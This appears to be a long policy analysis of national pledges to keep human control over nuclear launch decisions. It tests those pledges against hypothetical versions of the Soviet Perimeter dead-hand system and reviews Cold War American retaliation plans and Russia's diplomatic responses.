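France goes furthest in tying control of nuclear weapons to one person. Its March 2025 national report to the NPT's members states that only the President of the Republic can decide to use them. Setting the alert status of the forces is also the President's prerogative. At the 2026 conference, France added that closer nuclear cooperation with its European partners would not mean sharing the final decision or the related planning and execution.

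Rules that reserve the nuclear decision to the president exclude other people more effectively than they exclude machines. If a president activates an automatic system and then dies in the attack, the machine carries out a conditional order that the president gave while alive, and nobody else has decided anything. If the bunker is staffed by officers who are free to refuse, someone other than the president is deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. A strict presidential monopoly is therefore easier to reconcile with an automatic system than with officers who can refuse. France's commitment on machines comes instead from its promise of human control and involvement in executing decisions, made in 2022 and recalled in 2026.

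### Any machine, or only AI

AI does not appear in the joint paper of 2022, so the paper's formula applies to relays and 1970s electronics as much as to machine learning. The same is true of the sentence in the American posture review. The British government mentioned AI only to make clear that its pledge would hold even if AI were used. The wording of the Lima sentence is not limited to AI either, although the sentence belongs to a paragraph about AI and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it in a White House briefing as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. The wording also covers a simple circuit, whose decisions are no more under human control than a neural network's.

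Section 1638 is different because it concerns only "the use of artificial intelligence efforts". A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 alongside the *National Security Memorandum on AI* was also limited to AI. It listed uses that government agencies must avoid, including removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* reported that the framework would prohibit any system that automated the deployment of nuclear weapons, which is broader than the rule itself. The rule would not have covered an automatic system with fixed rules and no AI, like the one the Soviet engineers designed. Congress did refer to positive human action as a principle already in force, so its members probably assumed that other rules dealt with ordinary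 automation.

None of the four governments wrote an explicit exception into its pledge. The Americans promised a human in the loop "in all cases" and the British promised political control "at all times". These phrases matter because a decapitation strike is the obvious case in which a government might want an exception. The qualifiers do leave some leeway. The joint formula applies to "critical" actions, but nobody has published a list of them. The Trump administration's 2026 version drops the words "all actions critical to" and promises a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The drafters most likely just wanted to shorten a long sentence, but the change could make the pledge stricter, since minor steps now count too, or looser, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough.

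### What could hold a government to its word

Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that a legislature enacted, but its clause on human action is just a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. The clause blocks no spending, requires no report and sets no penalty. Members of Congress could cite it when questioning officials about a programme, but it cannot ensure that AI will strengthen human decision-making. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claimed that it "ensures" this in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

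The 2024 framework was closer to an enforceable ban, since it listed things agencies could not do. But it was an executive document, as was the posture review, and a later president can withdraw such documents without asking Congress. In August 2026, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its guidance on nuclear use to emphasize tactical weapons more. That revision is separate from human control, but an administration could rewrite a sentence on the human in the loop just as easily.

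The wording of the pledges has lasted so far. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (February 2025) treated it as uncertain whether concern about AI in nuclear forces would survive changes of government. Fifteen months later, the Trump administration kept the American wording. In Britain, Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government elected in 2024, repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*.

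None of the international texts is binding. France, Britain and the United States offered their paper as ideas that the NPT conference "could endorse". At the 2026 conference, the last draft of the final document had weaker references to human control than before, according to ICAN France (2026), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute reports that sixty countries, including the three Western nuclear powers, signed the Seoul blueprint. But it has no penalties and China did not sign it, as Fortune (2024) reported. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control but did not undertake to maintain it.

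American officials have described the commitment as firmer than the formula makes it. In May 2024, before China had made any such statement, the State Department's Paul Dean said that Washington had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control, according to The Japan Times. The promise in the joint paper begins with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were telling the other NPT members that they would go on doing what they already did. If that was accurate, they gave up nothing when they made the pledge.

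### Three versions of Perimeter

Witnesses to the Soviet system did not settle how much freedom the duty officers had, and that uncertainty makes Perimeter a good test of the pledges. In each of three hypothetical versions, the leaders activate the system during a crisis, sensors then register nuclear explosions, and the system loses contact with the leadership.

The two versions of the system with officers are semi-automatic. In the version with free officers, a small team in a bunker looks at the readings and decides whether to send the launch order. In the version with bound officers, someone must still turn a key to send the order, but regulations require them to turn it once the checklist is complete. If there are no officers, the machine sends the order itself.

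The table sets aside the word "informing", which raises problems of its own.

| Text | Free officers | Bound officers | No officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| British strategy, 2022 | Unclear: they are not politicians | Unclear: they are not politicians | Forbids |
| Joint paper, 2022; Seoul blueprint, 2024; French report, 2026 | Permits | Unclear: involved, but hardly in control | Forbids |
| American posture review, 2022, and NPT report, 2026 | Permits, if activation counts as the president's decision | Permits, on the same condition | Forbids |
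| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Permits | Unclear: nobody in the bunker decides | Forbids |
| Section 1638 | Permits | Permits | Forbids only if AI replaces the human act |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Permits | Permits | Unclear: the launch would be authorised |

The Lima formula is the simplest example of a pledge that a semi-automatic system can satisfy, because officers who are free to decide whether to launch are humans in control of the decision. Biden and Xi did not ask that the human be the head of government, be well informed or have time to think. If China or the United States had built this version of Perimeter, the formula would not oblige that country to switch it off.

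It is harder to tell whether the pledges rule out a system whose officers are required to launch. A government could defend such a system by pointing out that no missile flies unless a person acts, so a human can physically prevent a launch whatever the regulations say. It could also argue that the leaders made the real decision when they activated the system, and that the officers merely carry it out. American missile crews, too, are required to launch after comparing codes, and people don't generally think their obedience removes human control.

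That comparison leaves out when the decision is made. An American crew obeys a president who has just heard about a particular attack and chosen to respond to it, while the officers in the bunker obey leaders who gave their instructions before any attack and cannot change their minds because they are dead. At the moment of launch, nobody alive is free to decide. Bound officers meet the pledge if it requires only that a person carry out the launch, but not if it requires a living person to judge whether to launch. The phrase "human control over the decision" allows both readings.

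The joint paper requires control as well as involvement, and an officer who must turn the key is involved without controlling much. The American phrase "in the loop" requires less, since the usual test is whether the weapon can fire without a human act. The posture review does not define the phrase. The Pentagon's definition for conventional weapons would not help, because it requires an operator to select the targets, and neither the officers in the bunker nor American missile crews select theirs.

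Under the British formula, officers who are free to decide best satisfy the word "human", because their judgement counts, but officers bound by instructions come closer to satisfying "political", because they do what politicians told them to. Whether either group satisfies both words depends on whether a minister's instructions still amount to political control after the minister has died.

The Lima sentence probably rules out an automatic dead hand with no officers, even though a human activates it. If activation were enough to count as a human decision, the sentence would exclude only a machine that switched itself on. It is more reasonable to assume that Biden and Xi meant to exclude more than that, and the automatic dead hand is the most obvious candidate. The wider formulas don't depend on this assumption. If activation is the decision, sending the launch order is part of executing it,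 and a human must take part in that step as well. If activation is not the decision, the launch happens without a decision by the American president, which breaks the ordinary rule that only the president can order a launch.

China's white paper is the exception, because the quoted sentence gives a purpose for human control, which is to prevent unauthorised actions. A launch under conditions the leaders approved in advance would be authorised, and the leaders could be said to bear the ultimate responsibility for it. The demand that weapons be "under human control" counts against this reading. The loophole matters only if the white paper is read alone, because China has also affirmed the clearer Lima sentence.

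### What "informing" would add

When Stanislav Petrov judged the satellite alarm of 1983 to be false, he was informing a decision that was his superiors' to make. The Lima formula covers only the decision, so a government could replace everyone in Petrov's role with software and still comply. The joint formula also covers actions critical to informing the decision, so the government would have to explain why judging whether an attack is real isn't one of them.

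How much more the word "informing" requires depends on how literally one reads it. On a strict reading, a human must control every step that could change what the leader believes, including separating a missile's heat from the background, merging satellite and radar tracks, and drafting options. Machines have done much of this for decades, so under the strict reading, the United States would have been in breach on the day it signed the paper. The three governments described their pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, so they must have meant something weaker.

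A more plausible reading is that at each critical stage a person must be able to check what the machines report and pass on doubts. The officers who compare data in American warning centres already do this. Under this reading, a government still could not remove those officers to save time, and it might have to show that they can understand the software they check.

This reading changes some of the table's answers for Perimeter. Even free officers would have had little but the sensors' readings to go on. If their presence counts as human involvement in informing the decision, the word "informing" adds nothing. If the word requires that they be able to check the readings, the version with free officers fails the joint test unless they have another source of information. The American versions also use "informing" and raise the same problem.

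Section 1638 avoids the problem by omitting the word. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode described the result as a division of labour in which AI is allowed in early warning and communications while humans keep the final authorisation. Such a law would protect the human role in authorising a launch, but it would not guarantee that a person assesses the warnings beforehand, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a Soviet missile alert to be false.

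### The argument over loose wording

One argument for loose wording is that AI may help people keep control. In its 2022 strategy, the British government suggested that better-informed decisions could reduce the risk of miscalculation. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of software that processes satellite and radar data quickly, which leaves leaders more time. A strict rule on "informing" might ban a system that would make a president less likely to act on a false alarm.

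The difficulty of verification is another reason. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that states are unlikely to agree on limits because checking them would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. An inspector could count missiles, but would have to examine wiring, code and training manuals to learn whether officers may refuse to launch. No nuclear power is likely to show these to a rival. The details of a promise that nobody can check may reassure people more than they should.

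There are also diplomatic reasons for the short wording. Sullivan stressed that the United States and China had never before made such a statement together, and he took it as proof that rivals could still manage some risks jointly. Two months earlier, China had not signed the Seoul blueprint, which had the wider wording. Its reasons are not public, so the word "informing" may or may not have been one of them, but both presidents could accept the shorter sentence. A short text also helps governments keep their procedures secret. According to France's 2025 report, the country deliberately leaves the conditions for nuclear use unspecified so that an aggressor cannot calculate the risks. A government that thinks this way will not want to publish which officer must approve what, since an attacker could use the list to decide whom to kill first.

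Critics reply that the pledges focus on the wrong thing, or at least too narrowly. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear command still centre on the single principle of keeping a human in the loop, although the technology has advanced quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* criticises the lack of agreed rules for enforcing that principle. The Association wants the five NPT nuclear powers to negotiate a binding declaration on "effective human control", along with practices for reducing the risks of AI. The word "effective" would probably exclude bound officers, though the negotiators would still have to define it.

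The verification argument is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to clear definitions. Officials who design a command system can follow a definition even if foreigners cannot check that they do. If a defector or a leaked manual later revealed that the officers had no right to refuse, other governments could point to a broken promise, which they could not do under the Lima sentence.

The benefits of AI do not justify all of the vagueness either. They are a reason to be careful about restricting "informing", since a broad ban could remove useful software, but they have no bearing on whether the last person in the chain may refuse to launch. The four governments could have promised that no nuclear weapon would be launched unless a living person, knowing of the attack, had freely decided to launch it. That promise would have left every warning system in place and excluded the version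 of Perimeter with officers bound to launch. It would also have been awkward for any state that wanted to keep that option.

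## How Russia and other states have responded to the pledges

A government that wants to keep an automatic launch system has a reason to avoid even a loosely worded promise of human control. Other governments should find the promise easy to make, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. Russia, the one country known to have built most of such a system, went more than three years after the Western pledge of August 2022 without making its own. Perimeter may have been the reason, but the delay alone does not prove it.

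That inference works only if, without Perimeter, Russia would probably have made such a statement sooner. China didn't make one until Xi met Biden in November 2024, though no public evidence suggests that it has built a dead hand. A nuclear power can evidently stay silent for two years for reasons other than a hidden programme.

### What Russia declined, and when

Before it invaded Ukraine, Russia was willing to sign nuclear declarations with the Western powers. On 3 January 2022, the five NPT nuclear states jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had first endorsed in 1985. Belousov told the 2026 NPT conference that Russia had initiated the joint text (*Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2026). Russia invaded seven weeks after the joint statement, and the United States broke off its strategic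 stability dialogue with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

By then, the principle of human control was already associated with the United States. In January 2021, the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. The commission also wanted Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China separately. The joint paper that followed in August 2022 came from the United States, Britain and France. All three were arming Ukraine, which is enough to explain why Russia did not join the paper, whether or not Perimeter played a part.

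A better test came in May 2024, when Paul Dean of the US State Department asked Russia and China to match the Western statement. Either could have done so in its own statement, without signing anything jointly with the Americans. China made its statement six months later, and Russia held back for almost two years. But the request was public and came from a government arming Ukraine, so agreeing quickly would have looked like a concession by Russia.

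The Seoul summit of September 2024 is no test of Russia at all, because the organisers did not invite it.

Russia set out its position that December in a comment to the UN on military AI in general. The Association reports that Russia accepted human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint," listed several ways to exercise it, and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. Russia also opposed including "meaningful human control," "context-appropriate human control and judgement," and technical terms such as predictability and explainability in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

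Russia's complaint that the terms are vague has some merit, since two governments could disagree in good faith about whether an officer who is obliged to turn a key has control. But Russia could have proposed definitions, and it instead wanted the terms kept out. An undefined standard in a treaty would let other governments argue that a particular Russian weapon does not meet it.

The word "meaningful" would cause the most trouble for a Perimeter staffed by officers who may not refuse, so Russia's objection loosely fits the suspicion about Perimeter. But Russia had more pressing reasons to object than its nuclear reserve command. Its comment covered every weapon that uses AI, and Russia was fighting a war with drones at the time. Perimeter was built from fixed rules in the 1970s and 1980s and might not count as AI.

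### Russia's own statement

Russia eventually made its own statement on human control in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, dates the advance version to 2 March. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter essay, quotes the passage in English. Russia first restates its published doctrine, under which the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then says that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control" by the highest military and political leadership, and that this approach "remains an absolute constant" despite technological progress.

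The Arms Control Association's machine translation uses "strict oversight" instead of "strict control". Both probably translate the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean checking and supervising as well as commanding. If it means supervising here, the leaders watch over the nuclear forces without necessarily making every decision themselves.

The Russian text is broader than the Western ones in one respect. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning, planning and the custody of warheads, whereas the 2022 joint paper covers only actions critical to informing and executing a decision, and the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. The Russian text also does not mention AI, so it applies equally to old electronics. But the Western governments promised human control and involvement in "all" critical actions, while Russia promised only that the human role would be decisive.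 People can play a decisive role in the system as a whole even if a machine handles one step entirely.

Perimeter would satisfy the text if its officers are free to refuse to launch. If they must launch, or if there are no officers, Russia could answer that the leaders who switched the system on, who are the people the report names, made the decisive judgement. An opponent could reply that those people must be involved in the launch itself, and the text would not settle the argument. The sentence about the president, like France's similar rule, fits officers who must launch better than officers who are free to refuse.

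Russia also called its approach a constant, which indicated that it was changing nothing, and it has not announced Perimeter's retirement. The drafters presumably thought the system was compatible with decisive human judgement, or did not think about Perimeter at all. If they did, their sentence agrees with the testimony of Danilevich and Surikov that the General Staff rejected full automation. But it adds little evidence, because a government with an automatic system would have had a strong incentive to write the same thing.

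The drafters may have had Belarus in mind as much as AI. Russia has stationed nuclear weapons there, and critics ask whether this breaks the NPT's ban on transferring them. A promise of strict control from the top also helps Russia answer that criticism. According to *Messages from Moscow*, the report states that control over Russian weapons is centralised "in all cases" and "not transferred to anyone", although statements by the Belarusian president have been somewhat at odds with this.

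Russia did little to advertise its new position. Belousov's 5 May speech on nuclear disarmament covered NATO's nuclear sharing, French policy, nuclear testing and the expired New START treaty, but did not mention AI or human control. *Messages from Moscow* had expressed hope that the statement would open an area of agreement at the conference, which ended on 22 May without a consensus document.

### The item missing from Shenzhen

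In November it briefly looked as if Russia might go further. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Russia, China and the United States were negotiating over AI in nuclear arsenals ahead of a meeting of their presidents in Shenzhen. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the negotiators had largely set aside North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine and turned to subjects on which they might agree, including AI in nuclear command. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) adds that they also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war.

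Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) also reported the story. But all three outlets were repeating a report from the same Hong Kong newspaper, so their accounts are no more reliable than its anonymous sources. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had confirmed only that the three governments were exchanging views on an agenda.

Eight days later the presidents released a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

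None of the three governments is known to have explained the omission. They are very unlikely to have left the commitment out because it was too binding, since Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A clause on Ukraine was apparently cut from the final text. Raw Story's *'Not good': Mystery swirls around Ukraine clause removed from Putin-Xi summit deal* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, claimed Washington had asked for the removal. This is one leader's account of a meeting he did not attend, and it has no direct bearing on AI. But it suggests that the three presidents at the meeting bargained over the text and that any of them could have blocked a sentence. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and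 Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Putin and Trump both raised Ukraine at the meeting, but nothing they said about it appeared in the text. The presidents may likewise have discussed AI without mentioning it in the text.

Or AI may never have been as central to the talks as the newspaper's sources thought. The White House had announced that the talks would focus on nuclear proliferation, according to *Trump-Xi-Putin trilateral meeting at APEC* (2026).

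Trump and Xi may instead have dealt with the subject between themselves. The day after the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the understanding. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" may begin without a human, which would not cover a drone choosing a single target. Bessent did not name nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch falls under both versions.

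The Lima statement of 2024 was better documented than the private agreement Bessent described on television, because both governments published the same sentence after Lima. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week after Bessent's remarks that neither side had explained how the private agreement would work.

Russia may have been the obstacle to a three-way text, since the United States and China were able to agree on this much by themselves. But those two countries also had their own reasons to treat AI as a bilateral matter, because they are the main competitors in the technology. China was selective about the agenda too. Peskov said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament and that China opposed including it.

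The three governments could still take up AI in the new dialogue. Before the summit, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), from NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, argued that a clear instruction from the leaders to begin such talks would be a significant outcome. But the presidents set no timetable, and the precedents are poor. China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

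### Mexico's resolution

In autumn 2025 Mexico sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to *Messages from Moscow*, it passed despite opposition from Russia "and the other nuclear weapon states", which in NPT usage means the United States, Britain, France and China.

Those four states opposed the resolution even though they had already pledged human control. They very likely had some objection other than wanting automatic retaliation, so Russia's opposition is only weak evidence that Russia wants it.

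The states that made their own pledges but opposed the resolution may not have wanted the UN General Assembly, where states without nuclear weapons have a large majority, to begin writing rules for how nuclear forces operate. They have long resisted this on other nuclear questions, whatever the content of the rule, so in that case we could infer nothing from their opposition about what they plan to build. Or they may have been protecting software. Nuclear command includes early warning and planning, so a resolution covering all of it could restrict decision support unrelated to a dead hand. That motive would be more informative, because it would mean that a wider promise would have constrained them in ways their own pledges did not.

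The vote alone is not enough to tell these motives apart. The three Western powers had signed the Seoul blueprint a year earlier, so they were evidently willing to go beyond the launch decision in a document that suited them. This makes the forum and the wording of Mexico's text somewhat likelier explanations for their votes than the topic itself. China had not signed in Seoul, so the same argument does not apply to it.

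Countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing for commitments on AI and nuclear decisions. *Messages from Moscow* lists Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition, a group that campaigns for disarmament, as having asked for them in their papers for the 2026 conference. By then the five nuclear powers had all endorsed some form of human control, and the remaining dispute was over whether anyone else could hold them to it.

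### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India and Pakistan, which are both outside the NPT, have accepted the principle in different terms. The Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Like the Lima sentence, this covers decisions but not the steps that inform them. The word "remain" implies that humans already control these decisions.

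Pakistan went further in its own comment to the UN on military AI, supporting "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urging all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Russia had wanted to keep the word "meaningful" out of agreements. Pakistan also signed the Seoul blueprint.

Pakistan might be reluctant to give up the option of automatic retaliation. India, its larger neighbour, struck deep inside its territory during their conflict in May 2025, and Pakistan's government might well worry about losing its leaders in the first hours of a war. Its endorsement of the Seoul text may mean that it has no interest in such a system. But the endorsement also put some pressure on India, which has not endorsed the declarations of the military AI summits, so Pakistan's reasons may have been tactical, as a state's reasons for rejecting a norm can also be.

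North Korea has taken the opposite position in public. In September 2022, a month after the Western powers submitted their joint paper, its parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces. Under the English text released by the state news agency KCNA, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system for those forces. The law gives Kim Jong Un, as head of state, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons.

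The trigger in this law is looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet system was meant to wait for nuclear explosions and, by most accounts, a loss of contact with the leadership. The North Korean law requires only that the country's command be in danger, so a conventional missile aimed at Kim's bunker might be enough. The law is also public. South Korea has openly planned strikes on the North's leadership in the event of a nuclear attack, and Pyongyang wanted Seoul and Washington to know that killing Kim would bring a nuclear strike.

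The legislators may have used "automatically" to mean that officers with prepared orders must launch without waiting for Kim, rather than to mean a launch by machine. This would be pre-delegation without discretion. The published text does not describe sensors or a launch mechanism, so it is not evidence that North Korea has built anything resembling Perimeter.

It is evidence of an official policy, however, and a human-control pledge would oblige Pyongyang to repeal that policy or argue that it is compatible with the pledge. North Korea is therefore the nuclear state that would most obviously have to give something up now, and so far it has not made the pledge, which would require no change from Britain or India.

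### Was Perimeter the reason for Russia's silence?

Russia's position is harder to interpret than North Korea's because Russia has endorsed human control while keeping Perimeter. Russia was absent from Seoul because it was excluded, but that doesn't explain why it failed to answer Dean. Exclusion certainly doesn't explain what happened at Shenzhen, where Putin was one of the three people whose agreement mattered.

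The war in Ukraine explains more of Russia's reluctance. Russia joined the other four in a nuclear declaration weeks before the invasion, but stayed away from the human-control statement that three of them made six months after it. Its reluctance since then has extended well beyond AI. Belousov argued in May 2026 that no model for reducing nuclear danger can work until the causes of the conflict between the powers are removed. Sokov also describes Russia as reluctant to engage deeply on risk reduction in talks among the five. Because Russia resists so many measures unrelated to automation, its resistance to this one needs no special explanation. However, the war does not easily explain why Russia made its own statement while the fighting was still going on.

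Russia's dislike of Western-drafted norms explains that case. Russia accepted human control in its 2024 comment, rejected the vocabulary others used for it, and then affirmed it in its own words. The Western powers similarly promised human control themselves but opposed Mexico's resolution. But this explanation fits Shenzhen poorly, since Russia would have been a co-author there.

Protecting Perimeter remains a possible motive for Russia's silence. A state with that aim would avoid promises that might restrict the system and make one that did not, which is roughly what Russia did. But the Lima sentence would not have restricted Perimeter if its officers are free to refuse to launch. Perimeter therefore explains the silence only if the officers lack that freedom, Moscow wants to keep a fully automatic mode available, or Moscow did not want to invite questions about a secret installation. The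 last motive is plausible, but outsiders could learn nothing from it about how the system works.

Russia's conduct is weak evidence that the pledges threatened Perimeter. The war and the authorship of the texts explain most of what it did, and China's long silence shows that the absence of a statement may mean little. The negotiating record from Shenzhen would be better evidence. If it showed that Putin's officials had helped draft a sentence on human control for a non-binding declaration and then struck it out, it would be hard to blame Western wording, and Perimeter would be a much more likely explanation.

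## What the four pledging states had planned for retaliation

The United States once had most of the parts needed for a system like Perimeter. It had rockets that broadcast launch orders, sensors that detected nuclear explosions, and aircraft that could launch missiles if their ground crews had been killed. No public document shows that anyone connected these parts to send a launch order without a person involved, or that any American official drew up a plan to do so. There is even less public evidence of the idea in Britain, France and China, although the lack of evidence means less for China because it publishes so little about its nuclear forces.

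### American command rockets

Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, asked for a command rocket in September 1961, about a decade before Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*, the rocket would let leaders send attack orders even if the Soviet Union had destroyed the command posts on the ground and in the air. The first version, three small rockets at sites in Nebraska, entered service in July 1963, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* (1998). The permanent version entered service in October 1967 on Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. Each missile carried two radio transmitters instead of a warhead and could broadcast for up to half an hour.

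Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) describes how the launch crew commander loaded the order by dictating it into a telephone handset as a long string of letters in the phonetic alphabet. The recording could last up to 90 seconds. The deputy checked it, and they recorded it again if the commander had stumbled over a letter. The rocket began to play the message about half a minute after its last stage burned out.

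In the American system, people prepared the order and decided to launch the rocket. In Blair's account, Perimeter's apparatus carried out both steps itself. American crews, unlike Soviet ones, would also normally have had to check the message and turn their keys. The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left* suggests that a backup could have launched the American missiles automatically if those crews were dead, but offers this only as something "one would imagine". It adds that somebody would still have had to decide to use the rockets.

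The command rockets were always a small force, with eight to ten on alert in any year of the 1980s. The Air Force last tested one in 1977 and retired them all in 1991. The museum says secure satellites had made them unnecessary, while The War Zone links the retirement to President George H. W. Bush's decision to take part of the nuclear force off alert. The United States thus gave up its equivalent of Perimeter's rockets three decades before it made any pledge about human control.

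The sensors existed too. A study written for the National Security Council around 1960, now published by the National Security Archive, mentions a Bomb Alarm System that the military was then installing. Until new radars were ready, it would be the only source of definitive information about nuclear explosions. An engineer in the mid-1960s could probably have wired the alarm to the rockets to make a crude dead hand, but nothing declassified so far suggests that anyone proposed it.

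### Launching from the air

The usual American plan for surviving a decapitation strike was to keep a general where the Soviet Union could not find him. The National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System* dates the first flight of the Looking Glass command aircraft to 3 February 1961. For almost thirty years after that, a Looking Glass aircraft was always in the air over the central United States, carrying an Air Force general and a staff who could take over from the underground headquarters. Other aircraft formed a chain of radio relays from Washington to the missile fields.

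Crews aboard the aircraft could also launch missiles themselves. In an April 1967 test, one crew launched a command rocket from California by remote control. The Navy's E-6B aircraft still carry such equipment and could, under certain circumstances, launch Minuteman missiles without the underground crews. People aboard the aircraft would still carry out the launch, though an observer near the silo might mistake it for automatic retaliation.

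This arrangement may change. The War Zone reported that the Navy's next aircraft for the role would not carry the launch equipment, and that the Air Force had not explained how it would replace that equipment. Without an aircraft that carries it, the Air Force might find automation more attractive than it did in 1967, though there is no public sign that anyone has suggested automation.

### Standing orders for commanders

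American policy came closest to automatic retaliation through written orders rather than machinery. Pre-delegation began with air defence in 1956, when commanders received advance authority to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft. The National Security Archive says presidents were willing to make this defensive use "almost automatic". Eisenhower was warier of giving commanders wider authority. According to Burr, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

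By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) published the record of a meeting on 14 October 1968 at which Lyndon Johnson's advisers asked him to change the instructions. The existing version called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous."

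Burr calls the old response "nearly automatic", although no machine was involved. A general would have had to give the order, but the instructions had already settled which countries to strike and how heavily. This resembles the version of Perimeter in which officers must launch once their checklist is complete. It is less clear whether the general could have decided not to strike. In the National Security Archive's copy of the meeting record, the defence secretary says the old orders "ordered" a full response, whereas Eisenhower's instructions had authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons.

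The surviving texts do not show what the four states had planned, because censors removed the relevant passages. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, covers the case in which a nuclear attack has occurred and the head of Strategic Air Command cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His instructions for what to do next are still secret.

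Johnson approved the changes the following day. Commanders could now limit retaliation to the country responsible, and could scale it down if the attack was small or accidental. They were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. American leaders had found their plans for retaliating after a president's death too rigid, so they gave the surviving commanders more room for judgement. This is some evidence that they wanted humans to keep control of the decision, and because the meeting was secret, they were not trying to impress the public.

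It is unclear whether any pre-delegation survives. Blair presumed in 1993 that it did, but wrote in 2018 that Washington had rolled it back. Burr noted in 2012 that there was no public record of whether it continued or plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it. The human-control pledge requires a human in the loop when the government carries out the president's decisions, and a general following a president's standing orders would probably count. Even the version of Furtherance that Rostow called dangerous could have met this requirement.

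### Did officials study automatic launch?

The officials who came nearest to studying a system like Perimeter were considering launch on warning. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command worried that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos. They thought a "fire on warning" doctrine was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive's editors suspect the doctrine was unacceptable because it would have reduced the president's control. The planners hoped the objections would fade as warning systems improved and the procedures for reaching national leaders became more "streamlined".

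That passage shows that some officers would have accepted a smaller role for the president, but not that they wanted machines to launch the missiles. Their plan included changes to the launch crews' checklists, which would have been unnecessary if the crews had no part in the launch.

In the mid-1970s the Air Force wanted to launch a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite's warning, to make the American capability more credible. One Pentagon official supported the idea but expected "emotional responses in Congress", and the deputy defence secretary, Robert Ellsworth, cancelled it. There is no indication that the Air Force meant to leave people out of the steps between warning and launch in the demonstration.

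A Pentagon study of June 1978 considered the loss of the president. It said that if the United States were to rely on launching under attack, it would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" when communications with the president failed. Perimeter addressed much the same problem, which the American analysts wanted to solve by giving another person authority. They also thought that a president could decide within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

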